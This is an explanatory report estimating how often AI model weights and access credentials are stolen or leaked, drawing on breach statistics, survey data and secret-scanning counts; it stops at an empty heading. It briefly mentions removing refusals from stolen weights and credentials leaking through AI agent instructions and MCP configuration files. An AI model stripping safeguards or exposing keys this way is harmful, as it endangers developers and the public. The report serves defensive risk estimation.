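# How often AI model weights and access credentials are exposed or stolen: base rates and how to adjust them

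## What counts as a security failure, and what is a base rate?

Model weights are the numbers that an AI model learns during training. They are stored in one or more files, and anyone who copies those files can run the model. A thief can therefore steal weights from a frontier developer, a company that trains models at or near the most capable level of the time, and leave the original files in place.

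Too few thefts of model weights are known to estimate their frequency from those cases alone. Ordinary security failures, such as leaked passwords, storage that staff leave open to the internet, and files that reach the wrong people, are far more common. An estimate of the risk to frontier developers has to start from how often those failures happen, then adjust for how these companies differ from others, chiefly in the attackers they attract and the number of people and systems that can access the weights.

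### Why a copied file is a permanent loss

California's 2025 law on frontier AI, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a model weight as "a numerical parameter in a frontier model that is adjusted through training" and that helps to turn inputs into outputs. A single weight is worthless, but the full set holds the result of everything the developer paid for. RAND (2024), an American policy research organisation, cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both now old models. Running a model of that kind cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). A thief who has the weights avoids the training cost and pays only to run the model. The thief also needs the architecture, which is the structure the weights fit into, but RAND points out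 that it may be possible to work this out from the weights.

A company can cancel a leaked password and issue another, but it cannot revoke stolen model weights, because the copy runs on the thief's own machines with no connection back to the developer. The thief can also pass on further copies. Sella Nevo, who directs the RAND centre behind the 2024 study, said in an interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, that the developer also loses the ability to monitor requests to the stolen model, since they no longer pass through its systems. Whoever has the weights can also train away the refusals that the developer built into the model.

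Rodriguez asked whether the next generation of models would soon make a stolen one obsolete. Nevo agreed that this matters for economic competition between countries, though he thought a theft might still give years of advantage. He did not think the argument applied to misuse, because a model that can help someone do something terrible can still do so after its developer has released a better one.

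The size of model weights helps defenders a little: frontier models run to terabytes, according to RAND, which makes an unauthorised copy easier to notice or block. A company can also keep the weights on a few guarded servers. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with technical know-how, which is spread across code, documents, conversations and researchers' memories.

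### The credentials that guard the weights

A credential is anything that proves the right to enter a system, such as a password, an API key, an access token or a private key. This everyday sense is wider than the technical one and more useful for counting leaks. The *Glossary* from NIST, the American standards agency, defines a credential as a record that ties an identity to an authenticator, meaning something a person holds and controls, such as a password or a hardware key.

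IBM's *What is credential management?* sorts credentials by whether they authenticate a person or a machine, and some reports call the machine kind "secrets". At an AI company the ones that matter look roughly like this:

- **People's accounts.** An employee logs in with a password and, at a careful company, a second proof such as a hardware key.
- **API keys.** An API is a channel through which one program sends requests to another, and the key is a string of characters that goes along with each request.
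- **Service accounts.** These are identities for programs. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, insists that the account is the identity and the API key merely a credential it uses. The point is practical: a team that replaces a leaked key and never looks at the account behind it leaves that account's permissions as wide as before.
- **Keys in outside hands.** Cloud hosts, contractors and customers may all hold some. RAND lists vendors with access to information among the routes to weights, and it also considers the case in which a separate organisation runs the model on its own premises.

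Credentials differ greatly in the access they give. A customer's API key lets its holder query a model but not read its weights. RAND observes that most internal uses don't need flexible read access to the full weights either, so a developer can put them behind an interface that resists copying. The most worrying credentials belong to the few people and programs that can read the full weights, and to administrators who can grant that access. According to Maginative's *OpenAI Shares Insights on How It's Securing AI Research Infrastructure*, OpenAI described layered controls of this sort in 2024: central login, role-based permissions, time-limited access for researchers, and approval by several people for infrastructure changes.

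A leaked credential may also be invalid, meaning that it no longer works when someone tests it, so a count of leaked strings that ignores validity overstates the danger. But an intruder may not need a credential. RAND lists 38 ways of getting at weights, including misconfiguration (a setting that leaves a system or file more open than its owner intended) and extra copies on less secure machines.

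### Exposure, incident, breach

An exposure exists when outsiders can reach a credential, system or file, whether or not anyone does. For example, if an engineer pastes a working key into a public code repository on Friday evening and removes it on Monday, the company has had an exposure.

Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) clearly defines the two more serious terms, incident and breach. An incident is a security event that compromises the integrity, confidentiality or availability of an information asset. If a stranger finds the engineer's key and uses it to shut down a server, the company has had an incident, even though no data was disclosed. A breach is an incident with confirmed disclosure of data to an unauthorised party, "not just potential exposure". The company has had a breach if its logs confirm that the stranger downloaded internal documents.

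Whether an event counts as a confirmed breach depends on the company's monitoring. A company with poor logs often cannot tell whether anyone used an exposed key, so the event is recorded as an exposure or not recorded at all. Better monitoring can therefore raise a company's count of breaches even if intruders get in no more often.

Laws may use yet another definition. SB 53 requires frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents", but theft of weights counts as one only if it results in death or bodily injury. If someone stole a developer's entire model and no harm followed, the theft could be a breach in Verizon's sense without being reportable under that clause.

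### Base rates and reference classes

A base rate is how often an event happens in a defined group, called the reference class, over a defined period, before anyone considers the details of a particular case. For example, "ten per cent of companies have a breach" means little without knowing which companies and over what period.

Choosing a reference class is difficult because every organisation belongs to many. A frontier AI developer is also a technology company, a large employer, and one of a handful of firms whose files might interest a foreign intelligence service. The event may be more common in some of these groups than in others. Narrowing the class makes its members more like the organisation in question, but eventually leaves hardly any data. Statisticians call this the reference class problem, and it has no general solution. A workable rule is to include a feature only if the rate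 changes with it. Headcount probably qualifies, since more people have more passwords to lose. One can then start with a broad class and adjust for the features that matter, such as the strength of the defences, which RAND grades in five security levels by the attackers each should stop.

For AI companies, the natural unit for a base rate is the developer-year, which is one developer observed for one year. Five developers observed for four years make 20 developer-years, and two incidents among them give a rate of 0.1 incidents per developer-year.

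### Rate, share and prevalence

In an invented example, 100 companies operate for five years, which makes 500 company-years. Together they have 50 breaches, each a leak of internal files. In 20 of the breaches, the intruder got in with a leaked credential. Sixty-one companies have no breaches, 29 have one, nine have two and one has three.

| Measure | Calculation | Result | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
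| Yearly rate | 50 ÷ 500 | 0.1 per company per year | How often does a company leak files? |
| Share of known breaches | 20 ÷ 50 | 40% | When files leak, how often was a credential the way in? |
| Prevalence | 39 ÷ 100 | 39% | How many companies have ever leaked files in the period? |

The 40% and 39% figures are similar but unrelated. The most common mistake is to read the 40% share as a company's chance of a credential breach. The rate of credential breaches is the share times the overall rate, or 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04 a year, which is a tenth of the headline figure. The share can also change when the number of credential breaches doesn't. If the companies fix their other weaknesses and the 30 breaches that didn't begin with a credential fall to 15, the credential share rises from 40% to 57%, although the number of credential breaches is still 20.

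Prevalence has a different problem, which is that it can only rise as the period gets longer. The same companies at the same rate would reach about 63% after ten years. If a survey finds that 39% of organisations have "ever" had a leak but gives no period, readers can't calculate a rate from it. The yearly rate would be about 0.49 if the period was one year, 0.1 if it was five, and 0.05 if it was ten.

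### From a rate to a probability

The conversion between the two is

P = 1 − exp(−λt)

where λ (lambda) is the expected number of events a year, t the number of years, and P the probability of at least one event in that time. To see where it comes from, cut a year into small slices. With λ = 0.1 and twelve monthly slices, each month has a chance of 0.1/12 of an event, and the chance of getting through all twelve without one is (1 − 0.1/12)¹², or 0.9045. Daily slices give 0.9048. As the slices shrink the figure settles on exp(−0.1), also 0.9048 to four places, so the chance of at least one event in the year is 9.5%.

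Over five years, λt is 0.5 and exp(−0.5) is about 0.61, so P is 39%. Multiplying 10% by five gives 50%, which is the expected number of breaches per 100 companies. The share of companies breached is lower because some are breached more than once. In the example above, 50 breaches affected 39 companies. Because a rate counts these repeats, it can exceed 1, unlike a probability. An organisation that expects two exposures a year has an 86% chance of at least one.

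The formula can also be used to set an upper limit on the rate when no incidents have occurred. Suppose 20 developer-years pass without an incident. If the true rate were 0.15 per developer-year, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing no incidents, since exp(−20 × 0.15) = exp(−3) ≈ 0.05. At the usual 95% confidence level, we can therefore rule out only rates above 0.15, which is equivalent to a yearly probability of about 14% per developer.

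The formula assumes that the rate is constant and that one event does not make the next more or less likely. If the rate changes from year to year, the sum of the yearly rates can replace λt. Differences between companies are a bigger problem. If half of a group has a yearly rate of 0.02 and the other half 0.18, the average rate of 0.1 gives a five-year probability of 39%, but the actual probabilities are 9.5% for the first half and 59% for the second.

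Small chances compound across people much as they do across years. Nevo asked Rodriguez and Harris's listeners to imagine a chief executive who gives 50 employees full read access to the weights and is 98% confident that each one won't leak them. The chance that none of them leaks is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%. The 98% is an illustration and covers no stated period, so it can't be converted to a yearly rate, but the example shows why the number of people with access matters so much.

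### Two ways to miscount

The first classic error is to count only organisations that had an incident. An investigator who sees the files of the 39 breached companies, but not the other 61, would conclude that every company leaks and calculate a rate of 0.26 a year, more than twice the true figure. Collections of incident reports, including Verizon's, can show how breaches divide by cause, but they cannot by themselves show how likely an organisation is to have one, because they leave out organisations with nothing to report.

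Counting only disclosed breaches, by contrast, makes the rate look too low. A breach becomes public only if the victim notices it and someone then reveals it. If the 100 companies detect half of their 50 breaches and disclose 40% of those, ten become public and the apparent rate is 0.02 instead of 0.1. Dividing the public rate by both fractions recovers the true one (0.02 ÷ 0.5 ÷ 0.4), but outside an invented example the fractions are guesses, and anyone making an honest estimate has to state them. There is also no reason to expect the two errors to cancel out.

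Disclosure also varies between groups. Verizon describes a "culture of secrecy" around incidents and warns that differing reporting rules affect comparisons between industries, so an industry with strict rules can look worse than one with lax rules. The share of attacks that goes unreported is probably highest for the most capable attackers. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of attacks they knew of by well-resourced states had never become public, and RAND concludes that analyzing only detected operations would systematically underestimate how often advanced attacks happen.

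New reporting laws will narrow the gap only slightly. According to AGORA's copy of SB 53, a frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. These reports are exempt from the state's public records law. From January 2027, the office must produce an anonymised, aggregated summary each year, but the summary need not include a theft of weights that injured nobody.

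## How likely is an organisation to have a significant security incident in a year?

According to the fullest study of public incidents, a typical organisation has about a 9% chance of a significant security incident in a year, and the very largest companies have a chance of roughly a third to a half. In a British government survey, 43% of businesses and 69% of large ones reported a "breach or attack" in the past twelve months. The two sources count different events among different organisations, so a base rate for AI developers depends heavily on which one is the starting point.

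### Counting the incidents that became public

The 9% comes from the *Information Risk Insights Study* (IRIS, 2025) by the Cyentia Institute, a research firm that specialises in cyber risk. CISA, the American government's cybersecurity agency, sponsored the study. IRIS uses a database of more than 150,000 security incidents that the company Zywave has compiled from breach disclosures, company filings, lawsuits and freedom-of-information requests. The database goes back decades, but the study covers 2008 to 2024.

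Cyentia defines incidents much as Verizon does, so they need not involve disclosure of data. It sorts them into nine kinds: system intrusion, ransomware, accidental disclosure, insider misuse, fraud, physical threats such as theft, denial-of-service attacks (which knock a service offline), defaced websites and system failure. System intrusion has long been the most common. The headline figure covers all nine kinds, so a crashed billing system counts as much as lost source code, and the chance of a publicly known leak of files must be lower than that figure. The study doesn't give a separate yearly probability for each kind.

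The public record grew from about 450 incidents a quarter in 2008 to about 3,000 in 2024. To estimate the odds for a single organisation, Cyentia's analysts count how many incidents each organisation had in rolling 12-month windows. They treat the counts as samples from an underlying probability distribution and estimate its parameters with random-effects models. These models let each sector or size band have its own rate but assume that the rates are related, so an estimate for a group with little data draws partly on data from the others. The fitted distribution gives the chance of any given number of incidents in a year, and the study publishes the chance of at least one.

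A typical firm's chance of having a significant security incident in a year was 2.5% in 2008. It levelled off at around 6% in the mid-2010s and reached 9.3% in 2024, which is equivalent to about 0.098 incidents a year.

Some of this rise probably reflects better reporting. Cyentia attributes the early climb partly to new disclosure laws, and the plateau partly to attackers becoming more discreet. If so, the curve reflects both how many incidents occur and how many become public.

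### Size matters more than sector

An appendix to the study compares organisations by annual revenue. Only the multipliers below are Cyentia's. The two columns of percentages apply them to different base rates, because it is unclear which rate they should multiply.

| Annual revenue | Multiplier | If 9.3% corresponds to 1x | If 9.3% corresponds to 0.67x |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less than $10 million | 0.60x | 6% | 8% |
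| $10 million to $100 million | 0.67x | 6% | 9% |
| $100 million to $1 billion | 0.80x | 7% | 11% |
| $1 billion to $10 billion | 1.20x | 11% | 17% |
| $10 billion to $100 billion | 2.49x | 23% | 35% |
| More than $100 billion | 3.46x | 32% | 48% |

Multiplying 9.3% by the multiplier for a company's revenue band probably gives too low a figure for larger companies. According to the caption, the multipliers are relative to the median across all organisations, which would make the calculation correct. But the two middle multipliers, 0.80 and 1.20, average exactly 1, which suggests that they are relative to the midpoint of the six bands. The typical firm in the database is probably smaller than that, since businesses with revenue under $100 million have the largest share of incidents. If the typical firm is in the $10 million to $100 million band, then 9.3% already includes that band's multiplier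 of 0.67, and every figure for larger companies should be about 50% higher.

Older editions give the higher column some support. The Cyentia Institute's *IRIS 20/20* (2020) estimated that one in four Fortune 1000 companies, the thousand largest in America by revenue, would have an incident in a given year. For the top 250, Claims Journal (2020) reported Cyentia's estimate as about one in two. Neither group matches the revenue bands exactly, and the probability for the largest companies has changed over time. The 2025 study reports that it has fallen since 2008 for companies with revenue above $100 billion, by 50% according to its key findings and by a third according to its main text.

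Large companies also differ a good deal in how often they have incidents. Over 60% of the Fortune 1000 had at least one in the decade before the 2020 edition. If every company had faced an independent one-in-four chance each year, 94% would have had at least one (1 − 0.75¹⁰). A rate that rose during the decade could explain part of the gap. The rest must come from some companies having repeated incidents while others had none. The Cyentia Institute's follow-up post, *Could we have multiple security incidents in a single year?* (2025), recommends that risk models allow for repeat incidents and finds that their probability has risen substantially since the institute's 2022 edition.

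Sector matters less, and the evidence on it is confusing. In the study's main sector chart, a firm in the Information sector, which includes software publishers and telecoms companies, had an 8.4% chance of an incident, slightly below the 9.3% for a typical firm. Manufacturing was the highest of the chart's eight sectors at 11.2%, followed by the public sector (10.9%) and healthcare (9.1%). Finance was at 6.8% and utilities at 4.5%. In the appendix, however, Information has 1.55 times the probability of the median sector and ranks second of twenty, behind education.

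The Cyentia Institute doesn't reconcile the two charts. A median sector much safer than the typical firm wouldn't explain the difference, because a different baseline can't reverse the order of two sectors. If 8.4% is 1.55 times the median, the median is about 5.4%. The appendix puts manufacturing at 1.03 times the median, which would then be 5.6%, half its figure in the main chart.

A more plausible explanation is that the charts cover different years. Manufacturing's probability rose from about 2% to 11% over 15 years, and Cyentia notes that the Information sector is now well below its peak. An average over the whole period would therefore understate the current risk for manufacturers and overstate it for information companies. The appendix chart has no dates, so this is a guess. For a current estimate, 8.4% is the safer choice, and multiplying 9.3% by 1.55 to get 14% is hard to justify.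 The study also gives no combined figure for large information companies. Multiplying a sector figure by a size figure assumes that the two effects are independent, but some sectors contain more large firms than others.

### Which organisations belong in the denominator?

Calculating the probability of an incident requires dividing by a count of organisations, and nobody knows how many exist. The Cyentia Institute divides by the number that appear anywhere in its historical incident database. It calls the result an upper bound because the calculation leaves out every organisation with no known incident. Earlier editions also had a lower bound, and the Cyentia Institute's *2022 Information Risk Insights Study* (2022) published parameters for both. The 2025 edition drops the lower bound because the institute considers a more cautious figure suitable for risk management.

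An invented example shows how much the choice of denominator matters. Suppose 170 of 1,000 organisations have exactly one public incident each over 17 years, the length of Cyentia's study period, and the other 830 have none. If the incidents are spread evenly, ten organisations have one each year, which is 1% of all 1,000 organisations but 5.9% of the 170 in the database.

The 5.9% is also a floor. The denominator includes only organisations that have had an incident, and one incident in 17 years is 5.9% a year, so the average for the 170 could not be lower, however good their security. Cyentia's database reaches back before 2008, which lowers the floor somewhat, but its modelled probabilities for 2008 to 2024 run from 2.5% to 9.3%, close to what the method would produce even if hardly any organisation had a second incident.

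Rough arithmetic points the same way. Three thousand incidents a quarter make 12,000 a year, and if those are 9.3% of the organisations in the database, there must be about 130,000 of them. With a little over 150,000 incidents in total, that is barely more than one each. (The study doesn't state the number of organisations, and this calculation ignores repeats within a year.)

Cyentia defends the method by arguing that organisations prone to future incidents have probably had one already, so it excludes only "some extremely secure or lucky firms". This is reasonable for large companies, most of which have had a publicly known incident, but much less convincing for small ones. Millions of small businesses, such as bakeries, have no recorded incident but aren't extremely secure.

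The study's own figures show how much small firms distort the comparison. Its most quoted statistic comes from a chart that uses Dun & Bradstreet data on how many firms exist in each revenue band. In that chart, companies above $100 billion have an incident rate multiple of 620 and those below $10 million have 0.53, so the largest firms' rate is about 1,170 times that of the smallest. In the probability chart, the same two bands have multipliers of 3.46 and 0.60, a ratio of less than six. The first chart measures the number of incidents and the second the chance of at least one, which makes some difference for companies with many incidents a year. Most of the gap, though, probably comes from small firms that are missing from the study's database.

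The figure of 620 makes sense only as the band's share of all incidents divided by its share of all firms. Cyentia's text describes it as 620 times more incidents than there are companies in the band. Taken literally, that would mean 20 such companies had more incidents in a year than the entire public record contains.

### Incidents the public never hears about

The denominator makes Cyentia's probabilities too high, but the numerator makes them too low because incidents that never become public can't enter the database. Cyentia is confident that significant events are well represented, but concedes that the record is thinner for events that have no immediately visible effects or don't trigger a disclosure law. Ransomware is immediately visible, and leaks of customers' personal data often have to be reported by law. Quietly copying a technical file, which is the case that matters for model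 weights, has no such visible effect and doesn't trigger such a law.

Reports of incidents also arrive late. The database shows an apparent drop in the last quarter of 2024. To test whether it was real, the Cyentia Institute checked data from Feedly, a company that monitors news and other current sources for cyber attacks. Feedly's data contained over 3,500 incidents for that quarter, enough to account for the apparent drop. The institute expects to keep learning of 2024 incidents long after publication, so the most recent probabilities may well rise when it next runs the model.

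Uneven disclosure also affects the sector comparison. Cyentia attributes the public sector's high frequency to stricter disclosure rules than private firms face. It also suspects that the database counts subsidiaries' incidents under the parent holding company. For both reasons, a difference of a percentage point or two between sectors is weak evidence that one has incidents more often than the other.

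### Asking organisations directly

A survey can avoid both problems, since it chooses its organisations before anyone knows whether they have had an incident, and it can ask about events that never became public. The best recent one is DSIT's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), the latest in an annual series from Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which the Home Office co-funds. The research company Ipsos interviewed 2,112 businesses between August and December 2025. (It also interviewed charities and educational institutions, whose results are separate.)

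According to DSIT's technical report, Ipsos drew the businesses at random from a commercial directory. It oversampled large firms to have enough to analyse, then weighted the answers to match the country's 1.4 million employers. Interviewers worked almost entirely by telephone and asked for the senior person with the most responsibility for cyber security. The survey excludes sole traders, public bodies other than educational institutions, and businesses with no IT.

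In the main question, Ipsos asks respondents whether any of a list of breaches and attacks happened in the last 12 months, "even if they ended up having no impact on you". Fraudulent emails count even if no staff engaged with them, and so do attempts to take over an account. On this definition, 43% of businesses had a breach or attack. The figure was 42% for businesses with fewer than ten employees, 69% for those with 250 or more, and 63% in the information and communication sector, where Ipsos interviewed only 81 firms.

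Phishing, meaning fraudulent emails and websites that try to trick staff, is by far the most common kind of breach or attack. Thirty-eight per cent of all businesses reported it, and about half of the businesses that had any breach or attack experienced only phishing. Among large businesses, 63% reported it. The other 37% probably received fraudulent emails too, but the people who answered for them didn't think the emails worth mentioning. One large firm told Ipsos that it blocked over 1,000 attempts a week. The headline rate for large firms therefore depends partly on what respondents consider an attack.

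DSIT also publishes a stricter measure, cyber crime, which excludes accidental incidents and attacks that software stopped. By this measure, 19% of businesses and 48% of large businesses had been victims. Most of these cases still involve phishing, because an email counts as a crime if an employee engaged with it or if the sender aimed it at that particular organisation. Without phishing, the figures fall to 3% and 6%.

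The 6% figure is uncertain. Ipsos interviewed 155 large businesses, so 6% is about nine of them, and the margin of error for a figure of that size is around four percentage points either way. The figure was 15% a year earlier and 16% the year before that. DSIT treats the fall as statistically significant, but a single year is a poor basis for a long-run rate, so a range of 6% to 15% seems more reasonable.

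Some of the answers come closer to the theft of files:

- Three per cent of large businesses reported that outsiders had gained unauthorised access to files or networks.
- Six per cent reported unauthorised access by their own staff, including by accident.
- Of the large businesses that had any breach or attack, 3% said they had lost assets, trade secrets or intellectual property, or had them stolen. That is about 2% of all large businesses.

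The last figure is the nearest the survey gets to a stolen set of weights, but it rests on roughly three interviews.

The survey also shows why a rate should not be read as a probability. DSIT estimates that British businesses suffered 5.19 million cyber crimes in the year, or about 3.7 per business. Only 19% of businesses were victims, because a minority of firms suffered most of the crimes, and one victim in twenty had 100 or more. If the crimes had been spread at random, about 97% of businesses would have been victims.

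The survey can include only incidents that an organisation noticed and was willing to mention, and DSIT acknowledges that firms with serious incidents may be less inclined to take part. Only 7% of the businesses that Ipsos tried to reach completed an interview. Adjusted for unusable and ineligible records, the response rate was 13%, down from 27% in the last survey before the pandemic. Weighting corrects for respondents' size, sector and region, but not for reluctance to discuss a bad breach. The Office for Statistics Regulation's *Compliance review of statistics from the Cyber Security Breaches Survey* found the statistics clear and insightful, but criticised how DSIT communicates their uncertainty.

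### Why the answers differ several-fold

| Measure | Organisations in the denominator | All | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any breach or attack (DSIT) | British employers | 43% | 69% |
| Any cyber crime (DSIT) | British employers | 19% | 48% |
| Cyber crime other than phishing (DSIT) | British employers | 3% | 6% |
| Publicly known incident (Cyentia Institute) | Organisations with a known incident | 9.3% | 23% to 48% |

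In the survey, "large" means at least 250 employees. In the last row, it means revenue above $10 billion, so those companies are mostly far bigger. The range in that row comes from the earlier table.

The survey's headline figure for all businesses, 43%, is more than four times Cyentia's 9.3%, and phishing explains much of the difference. Excluding businesses that had experienced only phishing would reduce the 43% to about 21%, which is still more than twice Cyentia's figure but includes failed attempts and incidents that never became public. The survey's stricter measure, cyber crime other than phishing, gives 3%, a third of Cyentia's figure. The comparison isn't exact, because Cyentia includes accidents, system failures and fraud, which DSIT's cyber crime figures exclude. But the main reason the stricter measure falls below Cyentia's figure is surely the denominator. Four in five British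 employers have fewer than ten staff, and most of them will never appear in a database of public incidents.

The survey's figure is also much higher if one compares numbers of victims instead of percentages. Its 3% amounts to about 38,000 British businesses in one year, more than three times the roughly 12,000 incidents that a recent year adds to Cyentia's record, which isn't limited to Britain. Most crimes that businesses tell an interviewer about evidently never become public. Only 40% of businesses with a breach or attack reported their most disruptive one to anyone outside the business, and those that reported it to someone other than their IT provider most often told a bank.

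Most of the hidden incidents are also small. The median cost businesses reported for cyber crime other than phishing was £250. The median known loss in Cyentia's data for 2015 to 2024 was about $600,000. Large losses are more likely to become public, so the true gap is narrower, but the two sources clearly cover incidents of different sizes.

The survey's 43% or 69% suits a company that wants to know how often its staff will have to deal with an attack. These figures don't work as a base rate for stolen files, because they count an email that everyone ignored the same as a theft. Cyentia's model is the better starting point for incidents serious enough to reach the public record, and it is the only source here with separate figures for very large companies.

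If a company has already had a publicly known incident, it belongs in Cyentia's denominator. The objection that the 9.3% starting point is an upper bound is then weaker, and the main remaining concern is that it misses incidents that stay secret. For a company with a long clean record, 9.3% is probably too high as a forecast of public incidents. The survey's 6% to 15% for serious crime against large businesses is a useful check in both cases, because it doesn't depend on a past incident or on publicity.

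## How often do credentials leak, and how long do they keep working?

Any company with hundreds of programmers should expect some of its credentials to leak each year, and a leaked credential can keep working for years. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) has the largest count, 28.65 million credentials published in code during 2025. More than 64% of the credentials that GitGuardian found working in 2022 still worked in January 2026. GitGuardian sells tools that detect leaked credentials, so it has an interest in alarming figures. Academic researchers also find that leaks are common and that owners are slow to cancel leaked keys, but in their tests, scanners mistook many harmless strings for credentials.

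### How credentials get out

A program needs a key to use an outside service, and the quickest way to supply one is to type it into the code. A developer may do this to test a feature and then forget to remove the key. Even if the developer deletes it later, the key stays readable in the project's history, because Git, the software most teams use to track changes, keeps earlier versions.

Keys can also leak when the source code is clean, and a scanner that checks only the source code will miss those leaks. Demir, Vekaria and colleagues (2026), in *Keys on Doormats*, searched about ten million websites for working keys and asked the owners what had gone wrong. Of the forty owners who explained, eight blamed the tool that packs a site's code into one file for the browser. The developers had kept their keys in private server settings, as security guides recommend, but the tool copied the settings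 into the public file. One company had put "PUBLIC" at the start of a private token's name, which made the tool include it.

AI tools have added new ways for credentials to leak. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard for connecting language models to outside tools, and users set up the connections in a configuration file. Many setup guides tell users to paste their keys into this file, and users then publish that file with the rest of the project. According to *Agent Authenticator* (2026), 88% of 5,205 open-source MCP servers need credentials and 53% rely on fixed keys or tokens. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (2026) reports that keys can also leak through an AI agent's written instructions or through output that a program prints into the model's context, and that existing detectors cover neither route.

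Staff also paste keys into chat messages and support tickets. GitGuardian notes that they often do this during an outage, when a colleague needs access immediately.

### How scanners find them

Many providers give their keys a recognisable format. For example, an Amazon Web Services (AWS) key ID is "AKIA" followed by 16 capital letters or digits, so a scanner searching for that pattern will rarely match anything else.

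Passwords and many private tokens have no fixed format, so scanners look for strings that seem random. The usual measure is Shannon entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of the string's characters that are character i. Eight identical characters give an entropy of 0 bits, and eight different ones give 3. The weakness is that entropy measures only the variety of characters, not whether they spell anything. Basak, Cox and colleagues (2023), in *A Comparative Study of Software Secrets Reporting by Secret Detection Tools*, give an example in which the scanner TruffleHog scored "ThisIsAReallyLongString" as slightly more random than a real jumble of letters and digits. Extra filters help. Meli, McNiece and Reaves (2019), in *How Bad Can It Git?*, rejected any candidate that contained a common English word of five or more letters, or a run such as AAAA or ABCD.

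The last step is to test whether the credential works. The scanner sends the provider a harmless request, such as one that asks AWS only which account a key belongs to. If the provider accepts the key, it is valid. The share that passes varies enormously:

| Where the scanner looked | Candidates | Valid | Share valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP configuration files on GitHub (GitGuardian) | 24,008 | 2,117 | 8.8% |
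| Machines infected by malware (GitGuardian) | 33,185 | at least 3,760 | at least 11% |
| Websites, OpenAI keys (Demir and colleagues) | 1,037 | 181 | 17% |
| Websites, Stripe payment keys (Demir and colleagues) | 654 | 277 | 42% |
| Websites, all 14 services tested (Demir and colleagues) | about 2 million | 1,748 | 0.09% |

The tiny figure in the last row is weak evidence of how quickly owners cancel their keys. About 98% of the candidates came from one loose pattern for GitHub tokens, which also matched tracking codes and other harmless identifiers. For OpenAI, Stripe and AWS, by contrast, the failures were mostly well-formed keys that no longer worked. A low share of valid credentials can therefore mean either that the scanner matched too loosely or that owners had cancelled their keys.

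A credential that hasn't passed a test may still work. No outside service can check the password to a company's internal database, and GitGuardian has no test for 46% of the credentials it rates as critical. It also doesn't report what share of its headline count of 28.65 million is valid.

### What the public count does and doesn't show

GitGuardian monitors GitHub, the largest site for hosting code. In 2025, GitGuardian counted 28,649,024 new credentials, 34% more than in 2024, in about 1.94 billion public commits (saved sets of changes).

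Nearly all of this growth came from more people publishing more code. Commits rose 43%, and active developers rose 33%, from 17.1 million to 22.8 million. Credentials per commit therefore fell about 6%. Credentials per developer barely changed, from 1.25 in 2024 to 1.26 in 2025, but had been about 1 in 2021.

The 34% also depends on a revised count for 2024. GitGuardian originally counted 23,770,171 credentials for that year, which *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) describes as "a vendor measurement, not a census". GitGuardian has since improved its filter for false alarms and reprocessed its data back to 2021, which cut the 2024 count by about a tenth. Recalculating the old years was right, but it shows how much the total depends on the filter.

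GitGuardian also states that 1.5% of public commits contained a credential. This looks like a mistake. Dividing 28.65 million credentials by 1.94 billion commits gives 1.48%, so the figure appears to be the number of credentials per 100 commits. If some commits contained several credentials, the share of commits with a leak would be lower.

The public rate of 1.26 exposed credentials per developer per year is too high to apply directly to a company. More than half of GitHub's active developers in 2025 made their first commit that year, and many of the credentials they published presumably protected nothing of value. A professional team that uses scanners should expose far fewer credentials per developer. Even at a thousandth of the public rate, though, a company with 1,000 programmers would expect 1.26 exposures a year, which means a 72% chance of at least one. The chance of exposing a credential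 that opens anything important is much smaller.

GitGuardian found at least one credential in 5.6% of the public repositories it monitored. A repository contains a project's code and its history, so it may hold credentials from earlier years. The 5.6% is therefore a prevalence, not a yearly rate.

Keys for AI services made up 1,275,105 of the total, up 81%. They included 113,000 for the Chinese developer DeepSeek. GitHub blocks uploads that contain credentials it recognises, but GitGuardian notes that this protection is slow to cover new providers. Some of the increase may come from better detection, since GitGuardian added 105 detectors in 2025, many of them for AI services. Most of these keys probably belong to customers and let a thief run queries at the owner's expense, so the count doesn't measure how often AI companies leak their own credentials.

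### Inside companies

GitGuardian found at least one credential in 32.2% of internal repositories, nearly six times the share of public ones. These internal repositories presumably belong to its customers, who aren't a random sample of companies. Some may have bought a scanner because they knew they had a problem. Company repositories may also be older and larger than the average public one, and so more likely to contain a key.

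Outsiders can't reach a credential in a private repository, so it isn't exposed unless an intruder copies the repository. GitGuardian cites the theft of 570 gigabytes from the consulting arm of Red Hat, a software company, in October 2025. The 28,000 stolen repositories held customers' API keys and database passwords.

Credentials also leak outside code. Of the incidents that GitGuardian recorded inside companies, 28% involved credentials that appeared only in chat, tickets or similar tools, 68% only in code, and 4% in both. GitGuardian rated 56.7% of the incidents outside code as critical, compared with 43.7% of those in code.

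None of these figures is a yearly rate per company. The nearest is a count for 13 consulting firms, whose developers leaked 1,834 critical or highly sensitive credentials, an average of 141 per firm. Five of the firms accounted for 72% of the leaked credentials, so the average isn't typical of most firms in the group. The count also covers only firms that appear in GitGuardian's data on leaks, so it leaves out firms that had no incident. It does illustrate how employers can miss leaks, since developers often publish company credentials from personal accounts, where an employer that scans only its own repositories won't see them.

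In November 2025, criminals hid malware known as Shai-Hulud 2 in packages on npm, a public library of JavaScript code. The malware collected credentials from computers that installed those packages. GitGuardian rescanned the stolen data from 6,943 machines and found 33,185 different credentials. At least 3,760 were still valid, or a little over one for every two machines. On average, each valid credential appeared in about eight places on the same machine, such as settings files and the output of build tools. Only 41% of the machines were personal workstations. The rest were servers that build and test code automatically, which often hold powerful credentials because they publish the finished software.

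GitGuardian's full report puts the share of machines with more than ten credentials at about 30%, while its web page puts it at 44%. The chart on the web page supports the higher figure. But the chart must count some credentials more than once, such as those that appear on several machines, because it shows 405 machines with more than 100 credentials each. If those were all different, they would total over 40,000, more than the attack collected.

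### Do AI coding tools leak more?

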